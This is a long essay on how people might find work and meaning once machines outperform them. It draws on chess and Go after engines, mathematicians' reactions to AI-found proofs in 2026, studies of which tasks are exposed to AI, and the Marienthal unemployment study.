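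People can also receive only so much personal attention. If half of all adults gave one-to-one attention for 30 hours a week, the average adult would have to receive 15 hours of it a week, or about two hours a day. Children and very frail people would take up much of that, and some services, such as tailoring, don't need the customer to be present the whole time. But a healthy adult might not want two hours of paid attention every day, particularly if Trammell is right about what else there will be to do.

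Critics of Imas often object that not everyone can be an artist. He replies that workers don't need to be Picasso, and that their involvement only has to make a product feel as though a person made it for the customer. That opens the relational sector to people without rare talent, but not equally to everyone. A shy man who has worked happily in a warehouse for twenty years may be bad at hospitality and hate it.

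Poorer countries face a harder problem, and Imas says his argument works best for rich ones. Many developing economies grew by making standardised goods for foreigners who never met the workers. A woman who sews T-shirts for export can't easily become a nursery teacher for the families who used to buy them. Most relational work has to happen where the customer is, so it depends on local people having money, apart from tourism, migration and some handmade exports. If machines take over a country's export industries and foreigners own the machines, its people may want human services as much as anyone but be unable to pay for them.

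### Being chosen for being human

Customers who choose workers for being human would notice if those workers stopped, whereas nobody would notice if Restrepo's plumbers did. How much that is worth probably depends on what the customer wants. A patient who has had the same nurse for a year would miss that nurse, while a diner who likes human waiters would be satisfied with any of them.

Some customers would prefer a human for reasons that the worker would find hard to take pride in. Imas and Madarász think the pleasure of having what others can't have also helps to explain discrimination and social stratification. A butler hired mainly to show that his employer can afford a human has a paid role, and his employer would miss him, but he might reasonably find the job degrading.

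Friendliness can also become a chore for workers when it is what the company sells. A handwritten message on a cup is charming if the barista felt like writing it, but a barista who has to write two hundred in a shift is working to a target, and a customer who realises this may value the message less too.

A carer who knows that a machine would do the job better may be in the hardest position. If a robot would have noticed an infection a day earlier, the patient is worse off for having had her instead. The machine could do the nursing while she keeps the patient company, but relatives and neighbours can keep someone company too, and they would have far more time for it if machines had taken their jobs. The patient would need their company as much as a paid companion's, and they would probably give it for nothing.

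## Chess and Go after machines surpassed people

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. Professional chess players have known since then that a machine could do their job better, and Go players learned the same in 2016. Some people still earn a living from each game and millions more play unpaid, but the two games have fared very differently.

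### Human-machine teams

Kasparov had wondered whether anyone would sponsor, broadcast or even play chess once the best player was a machine. He responded by teaming up with one, in a 1998 match in León, Spain, against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov, who also had a computer to help him. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. This time they drew 3–3, because the computers caught the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would otherwise have exploited. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters and was open to any combination of people and machines.

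People called these teams centaurs, and for years writers on the future of work cited them as evidence that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone. Engines have since improved so much that it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in under a day by playing against itself, then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the best engines, without losing any. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, nearly all top-level games end in draws. People using engines outperformed engines alone for somewhere between ten and twenty years, whereas Narayanan hopes that people using AI will always outperform AI on its own.

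### Who plays and watches chess

Kasparov's worry about ordinary chess proved unfounded. Chess.com, the largest site for playing chess, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are dormant, but more than 10 million people used the site on a single day in January 2023.

The chess boom began in 2020, when lockdowns kept people at home, popular streamers took up the game, and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy that 62 million households watched at least part of in its first four weeks. Engines had little to do with the boom, since Deep Blue had won 23 years earlier. The pandemic doesn't fully explain it either, because chess surged in early 2023, after most lockdowns had ended. People also watched for reasons other than the quality of the moves. In 2021 a tournament between internet celebrities, most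 of whom were beginners, drew about 375,000 simultaneous viewers.

Engines made chess easier to follow. Broadcasts now show a bar with the engine's estimate of who is ahead. In *Go lives*, an interview with the American Go teacher Nate Morse, the game designer Frank Lantz says the bar really helps him as a casual viewer. But the figures support only the conclusion that machine superiority did not prevent a boom.

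Prize money for the world championship match has fallen. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, and Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. Engines probably did not cause the drop. Few later matches had a rivalry as strong as Kasparov and Karpov's, and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his time, had given up the title by 2024. New money has also come from events such as the 2025 Esports World Cup, which offered $1.5 million for chess.

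### Lee Sedol and the professionals

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 14 major international titles, by four games to one. Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans", as Janjevic (2016) reported in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*. The next year Ke Jie of China lost all three games against AlphaGo.

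Lee retired in November 2019. He said in an interview quoted by Business Insider that even if he became number one through frantic effort, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had kept playing for three years after losing to a machine, so the loss alone did not make him stop. By his account, he couldn't accept that the best human player was no longer the best player. He was also 36, which is old for a Go champion, and AI may not have been his only reason.

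Lee Se-dol has since lectured, designed board games and appeared on television. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, The Korea Herald, 2026) describes his latest series, "Unemployed Lee Se-dol", in which he tries work that AI can't yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks. *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (Yeon, 2026) reports that he calls himself someone who lost his job to AI and tells others there is no need to panic. Most people who lose a job to a machine don't have the television opportunities he has had.

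The professional Go players who stayed got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) graded 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 by comparing each with a superhuman program's choice. Move quality rose sharply after such programs appeared. The improvement was still sharp when the researchers excluded every move that matched the program's choice, which suggests that players were not just memorising its moves. Players' moves also became more novel, though the researchers could not tell whether this caused the improvement.

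Many players and fans would be surprised to hear that Go has become more novel. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that watching the same openings over and over was "very tiring and painful" (reprinted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence*, 2026). Shin Jinseo, the current world number one, chooses the same move as AI more than 37 per cent of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Go could have become both more novel and more repetitive, because a move that nobody had played before 2016 is new to the game even if fans tire of it once every professional has learned it.

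The improvement was also uneven. Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026) reports a July 2026 lecture in which Lee said that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest, because the top players made better use of it. One might have expected a free superhuman teacher to narrow that gap.

### Fewer people play Go

Go has not had a boom like the one in chess. The Nihon Ki-in (2025), Japan's main Go association, published these government estimates of how many people play Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The estimates include online play.

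| Year | Go players in Japan | Shogi players in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.05 million | 4.42 million |
| 2011 | 1.53 million | 3.93 million |
| 2016 | 1.40 million | 3.63 million |
| 2021 | 1.05 million | 3.37 million |

Go lost a quarter of its players in the five years after AlphaGo, but it had also lost a quarter between 2006 and 2011, when no program could beat a top professional on equal terms. Programs overtook the best shogi players in the 2010s too, and shogi lost only 7 per cent of its players between 2016 and 2021. If people were quitting because machines were better, shogi should have lost about as large a share of its players as Go. The pandemic may have made the 2021 figures worse for both games.

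The Nihon Ki-in has run deficits for most of the past thirty years, so its money troubles also predate AlphaGo. A committee reviewing its finances partly blamed payments to players, which grew from 29 per cent of the association's income in 1985 to more than half as the number of active and retired players it supports rose. The association now wants to cut this spending and says the players' pensions are unsustainable. In November 2026 it and two partner bodies were raising money from the public to train players.

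The evidence from South Korea is mixed. In *8 years later*, on Google's blog, Lee says that Go became even more popular there after his match and that students can now learn far more. Google owns DeepMind, so it stands to benefit from that story. Myongji University, which had the country's only Go department, decided to stop admitting students to it from 2025. *Closure of Myongji University's Go department will proceed, Seoul High Court says* reports that the university cited declining interest and its own financial problems. Ko (2022) reports in *Korea's only university department teaching 'Go' faces closure* that the department's staff opposed the plan. Interest could well have jumped in 2016 and faded since.

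### What players miss

Lee told an interviewer that Go had become a "mind sport" and that before AI "we sought something greater". For about five hundred years, professionals had built on the discoveries of earlier masters, and a strong player could hope to add new ones. *AI: Friend or Foe?*, a talk abstract from the Santa Fe Institute, says that superhuman programs forced professionals to rethink their mission. If the deepest knowledge of the game is in a program that anyone can download, a master's life work looks more like athletic training than research.

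The masters also lost authority. Morse says that an ambitious Western player once had to rely on stronger players' judgment, and probably had to travel to Asia to find enough of them. Now he can test a theory with KataGo, a free program, by trying a move and seeing how many points it gains or loses, which helps him a great deal. Human judgment still has some value, since Shin sometimes tells viewers that a move KataGo recommends is a mistake.

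Morse thinks weaker players have lost something else. When he was learning, he guessed where a game had gone wrong and tried another move next time. Beginners who check every move against KataGo start to treat Go as an "answer sheet", and he thinks they enjoy it less. Still, he thinks AI has been good for the game overall, apart from cheating. Morse took up Go after AlphaGo's victory, so he never had the sense of shared discovery that Lee lost. That loss may be worst for the generation that lives through the change, or the people who would have minded most may never have taken up the game.

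### Why people want human opponents

Cheating is the best evidence that players and spectators care about more than good moves. Someone who secretly copies an engine plays better chess or Go than an honest player would, yet the opponent feels robbed. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) noted reports of AI cheating in professional Go as well as chess, particularly as matches moved online during the pandemic, and Morse says it is now very common in online Go. Games against strangers are worth less to players who can't be sure they are facing a person, so cheating may do chess and Go more harm than the open use of engines has done.

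Spectators value what people achieve within human limits, even when a machine plays better. In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which let him place two stones before KataGo's first move and gave him a head start of about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. KataGo was playing without some of its settings for handicap games. Even so, few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win the match, according to Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Beat the AI* (2026). He received 250 million won and a luxury car.

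Players also want a rival with the same limits as themselves. A human opponent can get nervous, fall for a bluff or remember losing to you last year. Morse describes a handicap game against AI as a different kind of contest, in which "you aren't trying to beat the AI" but to keep your lead from shrinking. Tenths of a point decide games between strong programs, for reasons that even experts struggle to see.

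Shin can be proud of being the best human player, but that wasn't enough for Lee. He used a different standard, and no argument shows that he was wrong.

### How far the case extends

Chess and Go had an advantage over most work because nobody needed the result. If every tournament stopped tomorrow, fans would be upset, but no one would go hungry. The rules also forbid easier ways of reaching the goal. In golf, for example, a player who only wanted to get the ball into the hole would carry it there, so a machine that does this more efficiently doesn't threaten the game. Plumbers lack this protection because their customers only want the pipe fixed.

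A single tennis tournament can show the difference between wanting a job done correctly and wanting a person to do it. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its roughly 300 line judges with cameras and software because spectators wanted correct calls, but the players stayed because spectators wanted to see people play.

Even work on the players' side of that divide supports few people. The Nihon Ki-in pays about 430 active and retired players, roughly one for every 2,500 people in Japan who play Go. Some others make a living by teaching, as Morse does, but that may depend on the limits of today's Go programs. KataGo can show a student that a move loses three points, but it can't explain why. A machine that surpassed people at everything could also explain the move, and teachers would then have to rely on pupils who wanted a human teacher.

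The ordinary roles most like chess and Go are those where people come for the human effort or for one another, such as coaching a children's football team, leading an amateur choir, playing in a wedding band, teaching ballroom dancing or running a pub quiz. These roles don't require rare talent, and a better machine would not obviously spoil them. But many of the people who do them are volunteers or work only a few hours a week on top of another job. Interest in these activities could also shrink even if humans keep doing them, as has happened with Go.

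In *What if Everything Goes Right?*, Burke (2026) argues that leisure is "no real remedy to redundancy". He fears that even great human achievements would become wholly unnecessary spectacles, put on for amusement. He draws on psychologists who found that people feel they matter when others pay attention to them, think them important and depend on them. Fans pay attention to a champion and think the champion important, but Burke is right that nobody depends on the champion's moves.

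A weak club player may do better on the third. Players of similar strength give one another a good game, and if one stops coming, another has nobody to play. An engine set to a beginner's level could replace the missing player, but the cheating scandals suggest that it would be a poor substitute. The weak player's role is needed and takes no special talent, but it is small, unpaid and limited to one evening a week.

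## Mathematicians after the AI proofs of 2026

People need theorems in a way that nobody needs the result of a chess game. Once a theorem is proved, other mathematicians can build on it, and some theorems turn out decades later to be useful in physics or cryptography. This leaves mathematicians without the protection that chess players get from rules against copying an engine's moves, because a proof is just as valid when a machine finds it.

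According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear from around mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth formula. In September, an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) says the model worked for 88 hours. The year's other results included a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra,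 faster algorithms for two problems in computer science, and half of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics.

### What was left for people to do

Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis for much of the project, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In chess, teams of people and engines beat engines alone for ten years or more, whereas here the human partner fell behind before a single project ended. Such guidance is useful only while machines are worse than people at choosing what to try next.

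Machines also did most of the checking. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. By the next day, a group of independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checking programs, and it passed. This counts against Christian Catalini's expectation that checking AI's work will take people as long as ever, at least for work that can be written in a language like Lean.

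Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. Experts still have to do that, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. But the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is fairly short, so checking it takes a few careful readers, not a whole profession. A machine could help, but anyone who wants to be sure for themselves will have to read and understand the statement.

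Checking a proof takes far more work when it is written in ordinary mathematical prose. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once. Klainerman (2026) complains in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that they came with little explanation of their central ideas, so mathematicians now have to find those ideas as well as any mistakes. He also cites three researchers who found discrepancies between OpenAI's written argument on Navier–Stokes and the Lean version. Mathematicians are therefore badly needed as checkers for now. Not many of them wanted this role, and it will shrink as machines get better at checking each other's prose.

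People also made the results easier to understand. One of the two computer science problems asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Theorists had assumed that for a list of *n* numbers, the number of steps must grow roughly as *n*². *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduces this to about *n* to the power 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that saves only about 1 per cent of the steps on a list of a million numbers, so the algorithm is of interest for what it shows about computation rather than for its speed. According to Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

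The Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be run backwards, is a similar case. In July the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Other mathematicians could therefore confirm without Tao's help that the conjecture was false, but they could read his paper to make sense of why.

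People may well still want to understand mathematics after machines have overcome every weakness, but it is less certain that they will still want explanations from other people. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of his proof reached more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). This weakness may not last long. Five days after the announcement, a Lean version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who checked both versions by computer, confirmed it. Code that long is still not an explanation. But if a machine learns to explain as well as Tao does, mathematicians who want to understand a proof can learn it from the machine, though they would still have to do the understanding themselves.

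Mowshowitz mentions that Alessandro Masullo has a 940-page manuscript towards a separate proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though Masullo says it is far from ready. If he finishes it, nobody will need it to know that the hypothesis is true, but they might still be glad of it if it gave them a clearer idea of why.

The job left to mathematicians was to say whose ideas the machines had used. Five outside experts accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof in November, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it lacked proper credit for the human work it rests on. Klainerman reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge and AI on Navier–Stokes, has credited the ideas behind their approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Machines may become better than people at tracing an idea through the literature, but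 the demand for fair credit comes from people, whose careers and pride depend on it. There will be less credit to argue over if machines come to rely less on recent human ideas.

### How mathematicians took it

Many mathematicians were angry. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel prize of mathematics, declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). The same month, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president to declare an AI "emergency" (Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields medallist, said that OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field.

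Some of this anger is about how the companies behaved. Buckmaster describes pressure to release results before he and Alpöge had time to turn them into readable mathematics. He also says that when he threatened to make the circumstances public, an OpenAI researcher asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Duminil-Copin fears that mathematicians will stop sharing ideas in lectures and early drafts if a company can turn those ideas into finished theorems first. Better conduct could fix much of this. Klainerman wants universities and foundations to set up their own AI consortium, with enforceable guarantees that it won't share unpublished ideas or train models on them.

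Good manners would not relieve the sense of loss, which even successful mathematicians feel. Alpöge had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis using Claude. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), he wrote that it was natural to feel this was an end, "in my case a loss of a principal guiding light". He also called it "one dawn across science of something far greater".

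András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), "Understandably, mathematicians (me included) fear for their jobs". He thinks his colleagues often confuse that fear with the question of what mathematics is for. In his view, the aim is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He therefore argues that people should protect the human ability to explore mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. His position is generous, given that his own job is at risk, but it leaves open who would pay him. Funders who only want theorems will soon get them more cheaply from AI, and Juhász notes that mathematicians have often found it hard to justify their work to funding agencies.

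Young researchers have the most to lose. Klainerman writes that the announcements have deeply demoralised them and that some now doubt they have a future in mathematics. A doctoral student usually starts by understanding someone else's work and extending it a little, and AI can now do much of that. The student may get a result without learning what the exercise was supposed to teach. Planning is also hard. In a reaction that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Someone choosing a thesis topic that week could reasonably have thought that AI would not solve the biggest problems for years.

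Not everyone reacted this way. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) describes how mathematicians were already arguing in August about whether and how to work with AI. When Proofs and Prompts collected more than a hundred responses to the October release, Tristan Humbert worried about disruption to young researchers' work, while Ryan Alweiss was enthusiastic about collaborating with AI. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, titled one of them "There's never been a better time to go into math". Klainerman agrees. He already uses AI to explain papers, check his calculations and look for counterexamples, and he would welcome a model that could finish his proofs. That would free him to find the concepts that tie results together, which is what he enjoys most.

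Mathematicians late in a distinguished career can be this cheerful more easily than those starting out. An excellent AI assistant helps a professor with a lifetime of ideas, but it may also do the work through which a student of 24 would once have become a professor. Employers in other fields have so far treated young people in much the same way, keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer juniors.

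### Conti's fear and Klainerman's answer

Klainerman was replying in part to Gregory Conti, a Princeton colleague who teaches politics. In Compact's *Big Tech’s War on Human Achievement*, Conti predicts "more science but fewer, or no, scientists". He argues that people have wanted poets as well as poetry, and teachers as well as education, because these pursuits form a kind of person worth admiring, whereas AI produces only the results. When he gave Claude some historical sources for an article he was planning, it came close in a few minutes to the conclusions he had meant to argue for, which he found "phenomenally deflating".

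Conti's deeper worry is about vocation, meaning work that people do because they believe it makes a real contribution. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Jon Elster, that people can reach some states of mind only as a by-product of aiming at something else. A surgeon gets a sense of purpose from healing the sick, but wouldn't get it if he operated only to feel purposeful and didn't care whether his patients recovered. Conti thinks that once a machine can get an equal or better result at the press of a key, nobody can honestly believe that their work matters. Only play would be left, and "Human beings weren't made to have only hobbies." He extends this to people who work in complete anonymity, since many of them also get their satisfaction from feeling useful. He wants governments to pause the development of the most advanced AI.

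Conti says that every problem AI solves leaves people one fewer chance to shine. Klainerman answers that solving a problem often reveals new questions that nobody could have asked before. If Conti is wrong, the mistake resembles the lump of labour fallacy, which assumes that there is a fixed amount of work to do. But AI may solve the new problems too, just as machines may take the new jobs.

Klainerman mainly argues that proving theorems was never the chief purpose of mathematics. Early in the nineteenth century, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas changed all of algebra. In Klainerman's view, AI has been doing work like Abel's. He thinks the Navier–Stokes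 solution, for example, teaches little about real fluids because it relies on a specially designed outside force and behaves very unphysically. He would once have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to construct such a solution by hand.

He is persuasive about what mathematics is for, but by his argument mathematicians would keep their role only if machines can't do what Galois did. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, told the International Congress of Mathematicians that July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible, particularly because it demoralises the young, which is a reason to be careful about making it but doesn't show that it is false.

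He also gives three reasons for doubt. AI learns from finished texts, he says, which leave out the thinking that led to them. Nobody knows what target would lead a machine to discover calculus or genetics. And people's ideas draw on having a body, with its hunger and fear. But he concedes in a note that some systems also learn from their own attempts at problems, much as AlphaZero did at chess, which weakens the first reason. He wrote in October that handing all theorem-proving to AI was "a prospect still far from today's reality", but it seems much closer since the Riemann proof in November.

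Klainerman therefore doesn't really tell Conti what would happen if machines surpassed people at everything, because he doesn't expect them to. If machines invented the concepts too, the remaining mathematicians would be students of a subject that machines were creating. For someone who loves mathematics, that could still be a wonderful way to spend a life, though it is also close to what Conti means by a hobby.

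But Conti may be wrong about what destroys a vocation. A surgeon today knows that if he falls ill, a colleague will do the operation about as well, and this doesn't make his work feel pointless. People can evidently live with being replaceable as individuals. It would be different if every surgeon could stop without any patient suffering, as with Restrepo's plumbers, and worse if patients did better with a machine. Mathematicians would at least have an easier conscience than a surgeon who kept operating in that case, because nobody is hurt if someone spends ten years finding a slower proof of a known theorem.

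*Everyone a Darcy*, another reply to Conti, denies that the choice is between a profession and a hobby. Its author, barlowjon, points out that people still struggle to become violin virtuosos although others have already mastered the instrument, and that learners in many fields train on problems with known answers. Mr Darcy, the landowner in *Pride and Prejudice*, has no profession, yet he looks after an estate and its tenants, acts as a magistrate, and tries to be a good man. It would be odd to call all that a hobby. But his tenants depend on him because he owns the land, and defendants depend on him because he judges their cases. Most people have no estate, and better machines could run the farms and hear the cases. An ordinary person could still copy the rest of Darcy's life, such as caring for family and friends, trying out ideas in the garden, or encouraging someone at the piano. Other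 people certainly need some of that, though it has never paid much.

Burke fears that great achievements will become mere spectacle, and he imagines mathematicians exhibiting their skills as if in a circus. Millions of people can follow a chess game with the help of an evaluation bar, but very few can follow a proof in number theory, so mathematicians could not count on earning a living from spectators the way some chess players do.

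### Whether the case reaches ordinary workers

Prize-winning mathematicians are far from ordinary in ability, and some of what consoles them won't console other people. A mathematician can find it worthwhile to understand a proof that a machine discovered, but few payroll clerks would want to review a payroll run that software had already completed correctly. Other workers would share the shock of seeing a machine do the best part of their job. Klainerman remarks that educated professionals used to explain to other people why they had to adapt, and now face the same demand themselves.

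For a long time, people usually expected machines to take the dull tasks and leave the interesting ones. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* by asking 202 American workers about the tasks they do. The workers, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, rated 171 tasks from 22 occupations. The survey included a task only if at least three people who knew it very well were available. The questions covered whether a task felt valuable or like busywork, and how it affected the worker's wellbeing, status and wider life. A task counted as exposed to AI, meaning that AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a great deal, if it scored in the top quarter of an index based on patents.

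The exposed tasks were the more enjoyable ones. Workers associated them more strongly with creativity, novelty, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks involved meeting people in person, being aware of their feelings and building relationships. If that is right, what has happened in mathematics is not unique to mathematics. A designer, for example, might still meet clients but no longer design. Some designers would enjoy the job more that way, but many presumably chose it because they like to design.

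The study gives only a rough idea of working life as a whole. Ranjit and colleagues expanded it from 171 tasks to 10,131 by having language models imitate the workers and supply the ratings. The models agreed moderately to highly with real people on the original tasks, but people rated fewer than 2 per cent of the final set. People do most of the tasks on a computer, so we can learn little from the results about bricklaying or cooking. Patents show what companies hope to build, which may differ from what employers will use. Ranjit and colleagues say only that enjoyable tasks "may be disproportionately exposed".

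A comparison of whole jobs gives a weaker result in a similar direction. O'Neill and colleagues used a survey of 2.7 million people by Payscale, a pay-data company, to score 417 occupations. Each score is the average of the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place. They then compared the scores with two well-known estimates, from 2013 and 2023, of how exposed each occupation is to automation.

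| Estimate of exposure | Predicted score, no exposure | Predicted score, full exposure | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70 | 53 | 27% |
| 2023 | 60 | 64 | 1% |

In 2013 the jobs that seemed easiest to automate were clearly less satisfying than others. By 2023 this pattern had disappeared. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that it may even have reversed, but the new link explains only 1 per cent of the variation, so it is safer to conclude that job satisfaction is no longer a good guide to how exposed a job is to automation.

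The comparison can't show whether AI has changed how people feel about their work, because the survey ran from 2013 to 2015 and both rows use the same scores. The two estimates also measure different things. The earlier one gives the probability that computers could take over an occupation, while the later one gives the share of its tasks that a language model, with suitable software around it, could help someone finish in half the time. A teacher whose lesson plans now take an hour instead of two would count as exposed by the second measure, though she might like her job more as a result. This may also be why O'Neill and colleagues list teachers and therapists among the threatened professions while Ranjit and colleagues find that personal contact is relatively safe, since much of a teacher's work takes place when no pupil is in the room.

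Both studies describe machines that can do some tasks and not others, so they only suggest what might happen before machines reach superhuman capability. If machines take over creative tasks first and personal ones last, many people will have to look for meaning in their jobs mainly through contact with others. That would suit a sociable nurse better than a technician who chose laboratory work because he liked solving problems alone.

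## Work lost in Marienthal and work offered in a refugee camp

People with jobs can only guess how they would live without work. In Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people south-east of Vienna, nearly everyone had to live without it after the textile factory shut one department after another between July 1929 and February 1930. Demolition began a few days later. Ninety years on, the same municipality offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for nine months or more. At about the same time, an experiment in Bangladesh gave some refugees a job and others the same money without one. These cases help to separate the effects of losing a job from the effects of losing its wage.

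### Marienthal after the factory closed

*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what a team of psychologists found there in the winter and spring of 1931–32. In 367 of the 478 households, nobody had work. The team did not want to only take notes on poor people, so each member did something useful. They handed out clothes, ran free medical consultations and taught a course in pattern design, writing down what people told them along the way. They also collected library and shop records, a week's menus from about forty families, and 80 people's accounts of how they had spent a day.

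Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though the villagers now had all day to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. The main Social Democratic newspaper offered the unemployed a reduced price but lost 60 per cent of its subscribers between 1927 and 1930. A lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27 per cent, although it cost more than twice as much.

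Clubs cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing and still shrank. Between 1927 and 1931, the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members, and the German nationalist athletic club lost half. The cycling club, which helped members with their compulsory insurance, maintained its membership. A cremation society, which spared families a sudden funeral bill, grew by 19 per cent.

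Near the end of the study, someone on the team noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often. The researchers hid with a stopwatch and confirmed it, Christian Fleck recounts in his introduction to the book. Most of the women still had a household to run, which filled the day, but the men had lost track of time. One man wrote on his time sheet, "In the meantime, midday comes around". The psychologist Oeser, summarising the study, noted that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch and that people were late even for meals.

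Jahoda and colleagues sorted households by how they were coping. *Unbroken* families still made plans and looked for work. *Resigned* families kept the home tidy and cared for the children, but expected and planned nothing. *Broken* families had either fallen into despair or stopped trying to keep the household going. The table gives the results for the hundred families that seemed to need help most, and the team's estimate for the whole village. The incomes come from Lazarsfeld's *An unemployed village* (1932) and count each woman and child as a fraction of a man.

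| Attitude | Among the 100 neediest families | Whole village (estimate) | Average monthly income per adult man or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16 | 23% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | 48 | 70% | 30 schillings |
| Broken | 36 | 7% | 23 schillings |

The team used judgment to form these categories, and Lazarsfeld later admitted that nobody had checked them for consistency. But resignation was clearly much more common than either revolt or collapse. Some pleasures survived. Many families grew carnations and tulips on allotments where they could have grown potatoes because, as someone explained, "one needs also something for the soul".

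### Poverty or lost work

The people of Marienthal had lost most of their money as well as their jobs. Incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and when a cat disappeared, its owner assumed somebody had eaten it. One man wrote 130 job applications in his first year without work and got no replies. He then began spending half the day in bed. He told the researchers he did this to save on breakfast and heating, though it looks like apathy.

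Lazarsfeld's figures suggest that money mattered a great deal, since the unbroken families had about 50% more than the broken ones. But relief payments shrank the longer a person was out of work, so the poorest families had often been unemployed longest, which makes it hard to separate the effects of low income and long unemployment. People who were coping better may also have been better at finding a little extra income.

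The women are the best evidence that losing work did some harm beyond making people poor. They were as poor as their husbands, and many had lost factory jobs too, but they had not slowed down in the same way. The drop in library loans also suggests this, since borrowing a book cost nothing. But hunger and worry can also stop people reading. One woman who had read most of the library said, "God knows, we have other problems these days!"

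The relief system made the idleness worse. Anyone who did any paid work could lose their relief, and the authorities withdrew it from a man who had earned a little by playing the mouth organ. Neighbours started reporting one another for working on the side. Unfounded accusations rose from 3 in 1928–29 to 21 in 1930–31, while well-founded ones hardly changed. The unemployed of Marienthal were poor, and the state supported them on condition that they did no paid work, which is much harsher than simply not needing a job.

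### The latent functions of work

Jahoda spent much of her later career studying what the village had lost. She argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: a structured day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a recognised place in society, and regular activity. Psychologists call these the *latent functions of work*, because people take a job mainly for the money and get the other five as well.

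A former cobbler in Marienthal had preferred working in the factory because more went on there, whereas a cobbler sits all day with the same two or three people. He also liked being free when the shift ended, and he valued his evenings partly because they came after work.

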